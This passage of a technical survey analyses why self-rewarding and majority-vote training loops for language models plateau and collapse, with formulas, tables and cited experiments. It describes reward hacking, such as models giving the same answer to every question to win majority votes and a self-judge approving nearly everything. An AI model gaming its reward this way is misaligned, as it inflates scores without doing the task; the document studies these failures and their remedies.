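$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\rVert\le C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert.$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations from which the model produces the chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. If the representations converge and $C$ does not grow, the gradient shrinks to zero.

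A fading gradient can explain a plateau but not a decline, because a model that receives no gradient stops changing. A model gets worse only if its updates move it in the wrong direction. The labels may be one cause, since small biases in the judge determine more of them as the two answers become closer in quality.

The paper also includes a loop without rejected answers, in which the model only imitates the answers it rated highest. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth. Shrinking contrast between chosen and rejected answers cannot explain this decline, because the loop does not train on pairs.

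Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the chosen and rejected answers distinct by taking them from different versions of the model. In each round, the current model and the original one each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one, and the current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it becomes the new chosen answer. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

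After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary loop. Each round includes two DPO runs, so two rounds use about as much compute as four ordinary ones. But two rounds are too few to show whether the method prevents a plateau or only delays it. Old rejected answers may also cause the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland found, since the current model may already assign them low probability.

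SPIN, in which the model is always trained to prefer a demonstration to its own answer, can stall while the two answers are still very different. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, ran SPIN on Zephyr-7B and found that after the first round, the log-probabilities of the model's answers barely changed between rounds and stayed far from those of the demonstrations. They attribute this to too large a margin, which makes the loss small and weakens the gradient. However, SPIN resets the reference model every round, so the margin starts at zero no matter how different the answers are, and it can weaken the gradient only later in the round.

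The DNPO method changes both the labels and the loss. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of Zephyr's answers as at least as good as the demonstrations, so up to 30% of SPIN's labels were wrong. In DNPO, a stronger model scores both answers and marks the better one as chosen. DNPO also adds random noise to the reference model's logits for the rejected answer, and trains the amount of noise to reduce the margin. For example, if the noise lowers the reference's log-probability for a rejected answer by 10 and the penalty strength is 0.1, the margin falls from 0 to −1 and the gradient weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

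With Zephyr, DNPO's win rate against the baseline was 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate, as judged by GPT-4. The labels come from a stronger model, so this result does not show that a closed loop can escape stagnation by itself.

### Rounds that add little new data

A loop can also stall because each round's data resemble the last round's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure of this called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. Let $\bar\ell_{t-1}(\mathcal D)$ be the average negative log-probability per token that the small model from round $t-1$ gives to data $\mathcal D$. The gain in round $t$ is

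$$C_t=\bar\ell_{t-1}(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell_{t-1}(\mathcal D_{t-1}).$$

It is positive if the new data are harder to predict than the old. If the small model fitted the previous round exactly, the gain would equal

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\Vert\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1}),$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of round $t$'s text, the first term measures how far it has moved from the previous round's, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety.

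The gain is zero when two rounds have identical data, but it can also be zero when the data differ. For example, if the first term is 0.3 and the entropy has fallen by 0.3, the gain is zero even though the text has changed and become less varied. The measure also does not account for correctness, so a model that started writing random words would have a large gain.

The most detailed run used R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another learns to answer them, with majority votes as labels. R-Zero keeps the questions whose votes are nearly evenly split, where a majority is often least reliable. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 held-out problems from MATH.

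| Round | Accuracy of one answer | At least one of eight answers correct | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

All three columns fell after round 4, so the model lost variety without becoming more reliable. If it had only become more consistent in giving its correct answers, the first column would have risen while the other two fell. The accuracies count only exact matches with the reference answer. This may miss many correct answers, since the untrained model scored 68% on MATH in the paper's main comparison. Part of the decline could therefore reflect a change in answer format.

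Five other methods also improved, levelled off and declined within 15 rounds on the same model. The pattern recurred with Llama-3.1-8B and with a code-writing task.

### A judge that says yes to everything

When one set of parameters both writes and scores answers, the reward can rise because the scoring becomes more lenient. Write $R_\theta(y)$ for the score that the model gives its own answer $y$. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

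$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)]=\mathbb E\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

The log-probability term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The other term raises the scores of answers the model already writes, and is zero if the judge is frozen. A model could therefore raise its approval rate from 60% to 90% by writing better answers or by judging the same answers more leniently.

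*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in Command R7B, a model from Cohere. The training set has 56,339 prompts with explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a banned keyword, and DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B then wrote answers and judged whether they met each item, and its reward was the share of items it approved. By step 400, its score on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with automatically checkable instructions, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

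A comparison run with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that the collapse came from letting the judge change, although the runs differ in length. With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 82.4% in 200 steps.

As a fix, Dash and colleagues propose having the model judge each item up to eight times to reduce random variation. They also train it to judge, using examples with known correct verdicts and its own recent answers where its votes were clear enough to serve as labels. A penalty lowers its rate of "yes" votes on answers that failed at least one item.

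| Training for 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Correct verdicts, strong penalty, three votes | 74.8% |
| Correct verdicts, weaker penalty, three votes | 75.6% |
| With recent answers added | 76.3% |
| With eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

The full method gained about three points, and the sampling error of a single score on 541 prompts is nearly two points. The stabilised runs lasted 100 steps, compared with 400 for the collapse, so they do not show that the fix holds for 400 steps. The known verdicts are also an external signal.

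Uniform leniency would do less direct harm in a DPO loop because tied pairs drop out, but the loop would then run short of training data. The rising scores in the *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trial were a mild version of this.

### One answer to every question

A majority-vote reward needs no judge, but a model can still earn it without being correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, many from competitions. The reward came from a majority vote over 32 solutions to each problem. Accuracy on three contest benchmarks roughly doubled, and at first it rose as quickly as it did with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached, and then collapsed.

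The collapsed model wrote almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because when all samples give the same answer, each one matches the majority.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, saw a similar rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nearly all settings eventually failed. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data (about 70,000 questions, counting repeats). Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked much earlier, after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models also differ, but settings such as the batch size can clearly change how long a run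 lasts.

Their theory describes how a majority becomes locked in. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal update changes the odds to

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% in three updates, whether or not it is correct. The formula treats each question separately, so it predicts that the model will settle on one answer to each question, but not that it will give the same answer to every question. That would require training on one question to change the answers to others.

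To observe this sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained the model on single problems with a reward for confidence. On 22 of 25 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

They then trained the model on six other problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two unseen test problems still changed from wrong to right. These were the same two answers that had changed in the earlier experiment, so a small increase in the model's confidence may be enough to get them right. The result is therefore weak evidence about typical questions.

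How a run collapses depends on the reward. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy per token produced repetition. Runs that used majority votes or self-certainty, which rewards predictions that differ strongly from a uniform distribution, deteriorated more slowly.

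This ranking doesn't always hold. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with self-certainty as the reward collapsed after about 200 steps, while majority voting remained stable on the same data. Both rewards failed when the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions. Only the model already specialised in mathematics was partly robust.

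In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained with majority voting worked through the steps correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, which suggests that a collapsed model may still be able to solve the problem. *Co-rewarding* makes such shortcuts harder by also using votes on a rephrased version of the question, and it reports stable training on datasets where training with ordinary majority voting collapsed.

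### The number and difficulty of the questions

Small training sets can prevent collapse, which He and colleagues attribute to smaller, more local changes in the model. Runs on 128 or fewer problems reportedly stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more failed.

Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time it was sampled, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that votes on so few problems soon become unanimous, and then the reward no longer changes the model. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree, and the model can easily increase agreement by giving the same answer to all of them.

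However, the majority answers can be wrong even when training is stable. The trained model's majority votes were only somewhat more accurate than the untrained model's, so sampling more answers without training would have given much of the benefit.

The difficulty of the problems also seems to matter. On MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, accuracy began to fall only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps at the usual batch size. On DAPO, it peaked about halfway through the first pass. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, training remained stable for three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with an answer key. They could choose these problems without an answer key by keeping those where the largest share of the model's answers agreed.

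### Collapse with a reliable reward

A model's performance can rise and then collapse even without wrong labels. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs and checked each program by running it. The share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Test suites can miss faults, but the criteria for passing them do not loosen as the model changes.

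This failure also differs from the reward exploitation in the majority-vote runs, where the reward rose while accuracy fell. Here the reward itself fell, so the training method failed to optimize its objective.

The 200-step run used one random seed, but shorter runs showed the same pattern. Lin trained in successive "campaigns" of 50 steps, each starting from the previous model. Every campaign peaked at a pass rate of at least 94%. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the three campaigns ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With the penalty, they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each campaign to the previous campaign's damaged model.

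Longer chains, of ten 20-step campaigns, compared several remedies on the 7B model.

| Training | Pass rate at the end of ten campaigns | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

With early stopping, each new campaign started from the previous campaign's best model and ended three steps after the point where that campaign had peaked. Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final score, but scores still fell within campaigns under GRPO, by an average of about 17 points with either algorithm. If the scores are comparable with those of the 200-step run, even the best remedy left the model slightly below its starting level of 25%.

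Lin believes that training narrows the model's range of solutions, but these experiments tracked only the pass rate. Researchers did measure a loss of variety in the R-Zero run, but it used self-made labels, so wrong labels could have contributed to its decline. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models for three rounds on text the models had generated, without preference pairs or rewards, and found no consistent link between variety and performance. Average benchmark scores fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the 7B model and 1.7 to 2.2 for the 13B model. Neither model's average improved in any round, which suggests that the early gains in preference loops depend on choosing between answers.

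Collapse under a reliable reward may also be less common than the programming runs suggest. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model with an answer key, it kept improving after the majority-vote run had begun to fail. Lin's main runs used a basic algorithm without normalised rewards. Each campaign had only 50 training problems, so a small dataset does not guarantee stability either.

### Early signs of failure

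Learnable information gain gave the earliest warning in these runs. In all six loops that Wang, Li and colleagues followed, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Policy entropy, variation in the reward and two measures of varied wording gave no clear warning in the R-Zero run. Stopping after two consecutive low-gain rounds raised average accuracy across the six loops from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the result from choosing the best round with an answer key.

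Many other signs appear only once the damage has begun. Shafayat and colleagues saw the self-assigned reward and the distance from the starting model jump when accuracy fell. A developer could use these jumps to stop a run and return to an earlier checkpoint, but not to predict the collapse. In Lin's 20-step campaigns, the decline typically began around step 17, so a check at the end came too late to prevent it.

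Answer length can help identify what is going wrong. In *Co-rewarding*, answers became longer when the model was trained with an answer key and shorter when it was trained with majority votes. The entropy reward led the model to repeat a few tokens until it reached the length limit. A change in length is not a sign of failure by itself, since a model can also learn to solve problems more briefly.

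A short training run that ends in collapse may also show how suitable a starting model is for further training. He et al. report that the number of steps a model lasts under a self-assigned reward before collapsing predicts how much it gains from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

### How long the remedies lasted

| Remedy | Ordinary run | Run with the remedy | External signal |
|---|---|---|---|
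| Past rejected and future chosen answers, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* | Contrast shrank over four rounds | Higher win rate after two rounds; no longer run | None added to the original loop |
| Stopping at low information gain, Wang, Li and colleagues | R-Zero declined after round 4 | Training ends before most of the decline | None |
| Practice at judging and a penalty on "yes", Dash and colleagues | Down 19 points by step 400 | Up 3 points at step 100; no longer run | Correct verdicts |
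| Easiest third of the problems, Shafayat and colleagues | Peak at 400–600 steps | Stable for about 1,090 steps | None if votes choose the problems |
| Early stopping in each campaign, Lin | 11.8% after ten campaigns | 22.2% after ten campaigns | Results of running the programs |

The clearest measured delay comes from training on easier problems. That run stayed stable for three passes over a third of DAPO, which is about as many steps as one pass over the full set and roughly twice as many as the ordinary run took to peak. Shafayat and colleagues also tried stopping early, using a labelled sample of 1% of the dataset to find the peak. The best step on this sample was close to the best step on the other benchmarks. Stopping early preserves the gains, but it uses labelled answers and does not extend the period of improvement.

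Their simplest remedy was to take all the majority-vote labels from the starting model and keep them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with votes that changed at every step. For this model and dataset, relabelling with newer models added little accuracy and made collapse more likely. If the loop were improving its own labels, relabelling should have raised accuracy and made collapse less likely.

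These runs do not show whether larger models would fail in the same way. The models have 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and several of the most detailed results come from one model family, Qwen. A stronger model might train for longer before failing because more of its majority answers are correct, or it might find ways to exploit the reward sooner. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still describes the conditions under which label-free training works as unsettled.

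The long runs also cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly mathematics and code, where researchers can check a rising self-assigned reward against known answers or test results. Essays and advice have no such check, so a model that slowly adopted one style or opinion for every prompt might keep getting better scores from itself and from other language models with the same preferences.

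## A model of how shared parameters pull all answers the same way

Majority-vote runs by He and colleagues stayed stable on small sets of problems but failed on larger ones, which their formula for a single question can't explain. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. As the number of problems grows, each problem's own answer gets a smaller share of the training signal, while a change that affects every answer still gets all of it. This single-author preprint tests the explanation in simulations and on a small Transformer (the type of network used in language models), but not on a pretrained language model.

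### One problem

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the model gives + with probability $p=\sigma(z)$. The model answers three times, and each sample that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. Under REINFORCE, a rewarded + raises the logit $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded − lowers it in proportion to $p$. When the vote splits two to one, these updates cancel on average. The mean update therefore comes entirely from unanimous votes:

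$$F=p^3(1-p)-(1-p)^3p=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

GRPO ignores unanimous votes, since every sample then has the same score, but its mean update is $\sqrt2\,F$, which has the same shape.

$F$ is positive when the model favours + and negative when it favours −, so training pushes the model towards its current majority answer, right or wrong. The push grows with the model's confidence, from 0.058 at $p=0.62$ to a peak of $F^*=0.096$ at $p\approx0.79$, where the logit is $z^*=\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.32$. It then shrinks as confidence rises further, falling to 0.043 at $p=0.95$.

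### Adding a shared parameter

Now take $N$ problems and write the logit of problem $i$ as

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Each $u_i$ belongs to one problem, all problems share $v$, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each answer. In a language model, $v$ could represent a formatting habit, a bias towards short answers or a preference for a particular number.

Each training step averages the updates over the problems. With learning rate $\eta$, the logits on average follow

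$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The $F(z_i)$ term is the problem's own sharpening, and it slows as $1/N$ because each problem supplies only that share of the training signal. The $\langle F\rangle$ term is the shared drift. It does not slow, because $v$ collects the signal from every problem. The coupling appears squared because it scales both the gradient that reaches $v$ and the effect of $v$ on each answer.

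If half the problems lean towards + with logit $a$ and half towards − with logit $-a$, the pushes on $v$ cancel, but sampling noise will soon move all the logits slightly in one direction. This shift grows when the model's answers are uncertain (small $a$) and shrinks when they are confident (large $a$). With $a=0.5$ and a shift of +0.1, the problems that lean towards + push $v$ up with strength 0.067 and the others push it down with strength 0.047, so the shift grows. With $a=2$, the same shift gives 0.076 upwards and 0.084 downwards, so it shrinks.

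### The critical number of problems

A common shift doesn't have unlimited time to grow, because each problem's own sharpening eventually makes it confident. While the shift $w$ is small, the two processes follow

$$\dot w=\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w,\qquad \dot a=\frac{\eta}{N}F(a),$$

where $F'$ is the slope of $F$. Dividing one by the other removes time:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

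Integrating from the initial confidence $a$ up to $z^*$, where growth stops, gives the total amplification. The shift grows by a factor of $e^\Lambda$, with

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}.$$

The run collapses if the shift becomes large enough to reverse the answers on the other side. Writing $\Lambda_c$ for the amplification this takes, the critical number of problems is

$$N_c=\frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

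For $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=0.5$, $F(a)$ is 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514. In Ding's simulations, $\Lambda_c$ is about 2.6, which means roughly 13-fold growth. The formula then gives $N_c=2.6/(0.01\times0.514)\approx506$, while a direct fit to simulations with these settings gives 536.

The estimate of $\Lambda_c$ came partly from the same simulations, so the close match does not independently test the theory. The theory relates $\Lambda_c$ to the size of the initial noise but does not give its exact value. The fitted value ranged from 2.1 to 3.6 across twelve sets of simulations, which would put $N_c$ here between about 410 and 700.

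How the critical size scales is a better test of the formula. Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical size from 5,750 problems to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square relationship. Raising the initial confidence from 0.15 to 1.1 increased the critical size from 189 to 8,740, while a 16-fold increase in batch size only roughly doubled it. When every problem started with a logit of at least 1.4, no answer changed in any run, even with ten times the usual training. In runs above the critical size, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing.

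This could help explain why Shafayat and colleagues' training stayed stable for longer on the easiest third of DAPO than on the full set. The easiest third had fewer problems, and the votes on them already agreed more often. Under the theory, both differences should make training more stable.

### Transfer that protects the current answers

A real network has many shared parameters, and the kernel, which measures how a training step on one problem moves another, summarises their effects. Ding separates two kinds of coupling between problems. The shared coupling, $k_u$, measures how far a step on one problem moves all the other logits in the same direction, whatever their current answers, and this drives collapse. The protective coupling, $k_s$, measures how far sharpening one problem also sharpens the others, each towards the answer it already favours. If $k'_d$ is the part of the kernel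 specific to each problem, the amplification becomes

$$\Lambda=\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}\cdot\frac{Nk_u}{k'_d+Nk_s}.$$

Protective coupling makes $\Lambda$ level off as $N$ grows, where it would otherwise keep increasing. If $\Lambda$ levels off below $\Lambda_c$, collapse does not occur, however many problems there are.

In the earlier example, $k'_d=1$ and $k_u=0.01$. A protective coupling of $k_s=0.0009$ would raise the critical size from 506 to about 930. At $k_s=0.0016$, the formula gives about 2,700, but only 44% of simulated runs collapsed even with 32,768 problems, so the formula underestimates the protection there. At $k_s=0.0025$ and above, no runs collapsed at any size tested.

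Transfer between problems can thus either keep their answers distinct or pull them all towards one answer. Transfer that keeps them distinct strengthens the answers the model currently favours, whether or not they are correct, so it can also make the model more confident in its existing mistakes.

### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Brief training with correct labels brought its accuracy to between 82% and 92%, depending on the version. Ding then switched to majority-vote training without labels.

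In the plain network, the shared parameters strongly coupled the answers. Another version removed this coupling by running the network on the original digits and again with their two halves swapped, then subtracting one output from the other. A parameter change that raises both outputs equally cancels out. Adding a bias, an adjustable number that affects every answer equally, restored the coupling. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training problems ended with the same answer.

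| Network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Plain | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Shared direction restored, weak | 132 of 168 |
| Shared direction restored, strong | 335 of 336 |

This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation between coupling and collapse. But subtraction also forces the network to give opposite answers when the halves are exchanged, so it cannot give the same answer to every possible input, and the absence of collapse is partly built in. This reversal rule is also true of the task itself, so subtraction gives the network information that the developers of a language model would rarely have.

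Collapse became more common in the plain network with more training problems and with a less confident starting model, as the theory predicts. To predict individual outcomes, Ding measured the couplings before majority-vote training and used them to simulate each of 154 combinations of settings and training-set size. In 71% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. In 43 of the 44 errors, the simulation missed a collapse.

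The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk. In 87% of comparisons between a run that collapsed and one that did not, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk. Much of this accuracy came from correctly predicting that networks without a shared direction were safe. For one plain network, the theory predicted almost no amplification, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

The errors arise partly because the kernel changes during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass over the data, while the shared coupling only halved. The plain networks' kernels changed much less, so their unexpected collapses must have other causes. Measurements taken before training could help developers compare models but could not show that a run is safe.

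### Balanced answers that are still wrong

If collapse means giving the same answer to every problem, a natural remedy is to reward varied answers. Ding added a bonus for the entropy of the answers pooled over each batch, which for two possible answers is highest when half are + and half are −. The theory predicts that a weight of 0.5 is always enough to suppress the common shift, and in simulations it prevented collapse without reducing accuracy.

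In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight with a weight of 0.25, and none of 24 with a weight of 0.5 or more. Accuracy still fell to about the level of guessing. The network had other shared directions, which raised some answers and lowered others while keeping the totals balanced. Once the bonus blocked the uniform shift, one of these directions grew instead, and the network gave confident answers based on a rule unrelated to the task. Checking only for repeated answers would not have revealed this failure.

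### Related questions, even with correct labels

Shared parameters can reduce the variety of answers even when the labels are correct. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied training with an answer key and found two effects that reinforce each other. A small group of samples misses some correct solutions, and a training update on one question then affects related questions.

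To see the sampling effect, suppose a model uses one correct method with probability 0.5, another correct method with probability 0.1 and a wrong method with probability 0.4. In a group of eight samples, five use the common correct method, three use the wrong one and none use the rare correct one. After a unit GRPO step on the logits, the probabilities become about 0.70, 0.09 and 0.21. The rare correct method was never labelled wrong, but it is now less likely to appear in the next group.

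Fan and colleagues used a simple classifier of cats and dogs to show that training on one question can change the answers to others. They trained it only on Persian cats and accepted both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct, but it eventually gave just one of these labels. Its accuracy on Siamese cats also fell, and it fell faster when the two breeds had more similar features.

Their evidence from a language model is less direct. They compared Qwen3-0.6B's gradients for 1,000 random pairs of GSM8K questions and found consistently positive overlap. This supports the assumption that updates spread between school maths problems. They did not test unrelated problems for comparison, so the result does not show that updates spread more between closely related ones.

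Their main remedy gives more weight to correct samples on questions where few samples are correct. With Qwen3-8B, it gave an average 73.8% chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples, compared with 71.3% for ordinary GRPO. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the remedy prevents a late collapse. In a self-labelled loop, the same rule would give extra weight to narrow majorities, which are less reliable.

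### How much exploration is enough

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, ask how strongly training must encourage varied answers to a single question. Their theory leaves out the coupling between questions. In the simplest case, a sample's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an added term with coefficient $c$ pulls all $n$ possible answers towards equal probability. If one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

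$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M).$$

This gives three regimes. Below $c=1/n$, the model almost always settles mainly on one answer. Above $c=n/(4(n-1))$, it always returns to equal probabilities. Between these values, the result depends on the starting probabilities. With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. At $c=0.2$, the forces balance at $M=0.24$ and $M=0.76$. A leading answer that starts above 0.24 moves to 0.76, and one that starts below 0.24 loses its lead. Preventing collapse early therefore takes less exploration than reversing it later.

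The effect of a bonus for rare answers depends on whether developers add it before or after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight samples agree, so the majority reward gives each of them 1 more than the remaining sample. Hwang and Hwang give each answer a bonus of $-\log$ of its share of the group, so the rare answer's bonus is larger by $\log 7=1.95$. If developers add the bonus before the division, its coefficient must exceed $1/1.95=0.51$ to favour the rare answer. The division increases the reward gap to 3.02, so if they add the bonus afterwards, the coefficient must exceed 1.55.

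They tested this on free-form maths with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 MATH-500 problems, selected so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, 66–79% of the initially undecided problems ended with at least 95% of their answers the same. Applying the bonus before the division, with a coefficient of 0.6, reduced that share to at most 2% in all six runs. When the bonus was applied after the division with the same coefficient, the share was 62–77%.

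| Model | One answer correct | At least one of 32 correct | Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | not reported | 60.3% |
| Trained without bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained with bonus before division | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but removed nearly all the gain in single-answer accuracy. Even when a separate model chose among the samples, the untrained model did best. Hwang and Hwang prove that, within their model, exploration that treats all answers alike cannot change the order of the answers. Such exploration can delay or soften the choice of a wrong majority answer but cannot replace that answer with the right one.

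Another of their experiments provides some evidence of a shared pull in a pretrained language model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Ten runs that started with nearly equal probabilities for all letters later collapsed. In nine runs, every question ended with the same most likely letter, and in the other, 92% did. By contrast, when they trained the model without exploration to create a collapsed starting point, its answers covered nine of the ten letters. These results fit Ding's account of undecided problems moving together. But in the nearly equal starting state, 70% of the questions already shared a most likely letter, so the model did not start from balanced preferences.

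### From majority votes to preference pairs

None of these experiments trained on DPO pairs. For two possible answers, the connection is simple to calculate. If three samples split two to one, the majority answer becomes chosen and the other rejected. At a margin of zero, the mean DPO update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[3p^2(1-p)-3p(1-p)^2\right]=\frac{3\beta}{2}F.$$

The first step therefore has the same form as in Ding's model, and undecided problems should amplify a common shift in the same way. Later steps differ because DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows and its labels stay fixed until the next round, so the critical size could be quite different.

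When a model scores its own answers, a common shift may start without noise. If the judge prefers longer answers on most prompts, the pushes on a shared preference for length all point the same way, so $\langle F\rangle$ is nonzero from the first step. The always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues describe could be a similar case, since a general tendency to answer "Yes" raises the reward on every prompt. Confident initial answers would offer little protection, because the model's confidence would already reflect the bias.

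## Mathematical results on what a self-labelled loop can gain

Shared parameters help explain how a self-labelled loop can fail. Researchers have also analysed idealised versions of the loop to prove how much it could gain if nothing went wrong.

A closed loop can gain only from something the model already holds but rarely uses when it generates answers. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can quickly compute the probability of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is much harder. In the worst case, this search is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

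Suppose an answer starts with word A with probability 0.6 and with word B with probability 0.4. After A, the model splits evenly between two endings, and after B it always gives the same ending. The most probable complete answer starts with B and has probability 0.4, against 0.3 for each answer that starts with A. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at every step, so it would choose A and miss this answer. It is certain to find the most probable answer only if that answer has more than half of the probability.

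### The target of sharpening

In the theorems, the model's score for an answer, its self-reward, is the answer's log-probability under the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

Let $y^*(x)$ be the answer with the highest score. A trained model counts as sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts. This definition does not require $y^*(x)$ to be correct. The framework also allows majority votes and scores from a judging prompt, but the proofs cover only log-probability.

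How easily a model can sharpen itself depends on how often it already produces its top answer. The coverage coefficient measures this:

$$C=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

It equals the average number of samples needed to see the top answer once.

### A model that gives its best answer one time in five

An example model gives one answer in 20% of its samples and each of eight other answers in 10%. The 20% answer is the most probable, so the model's coverage coefficient is 5. Developers draw $N$ samples, keep the one with the highest probability and train the model to imitate it. The table gives each answer's chance of being kept, with ties broken at random.

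| Samples per prompt | Top answer | Any particular other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 5% |
| 8 | 83% | 2% |
| 16 | 97% | 0.4% |

If training reproduces the kept answers exactly, these percentages become the new model's probabilities. When the most probable answer is correct, training on the best of 16 samples raises accuracy from 20% to 97%. The starting model could have reached 97% by sampling 16 answers and choosing the most probable one, so the gain is that the new model needs only one sample.

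If the top answer is wrong and one of the others is correct, accuracy falls from 10% to 0.4%. Drawing more samples lowers accuracy further.

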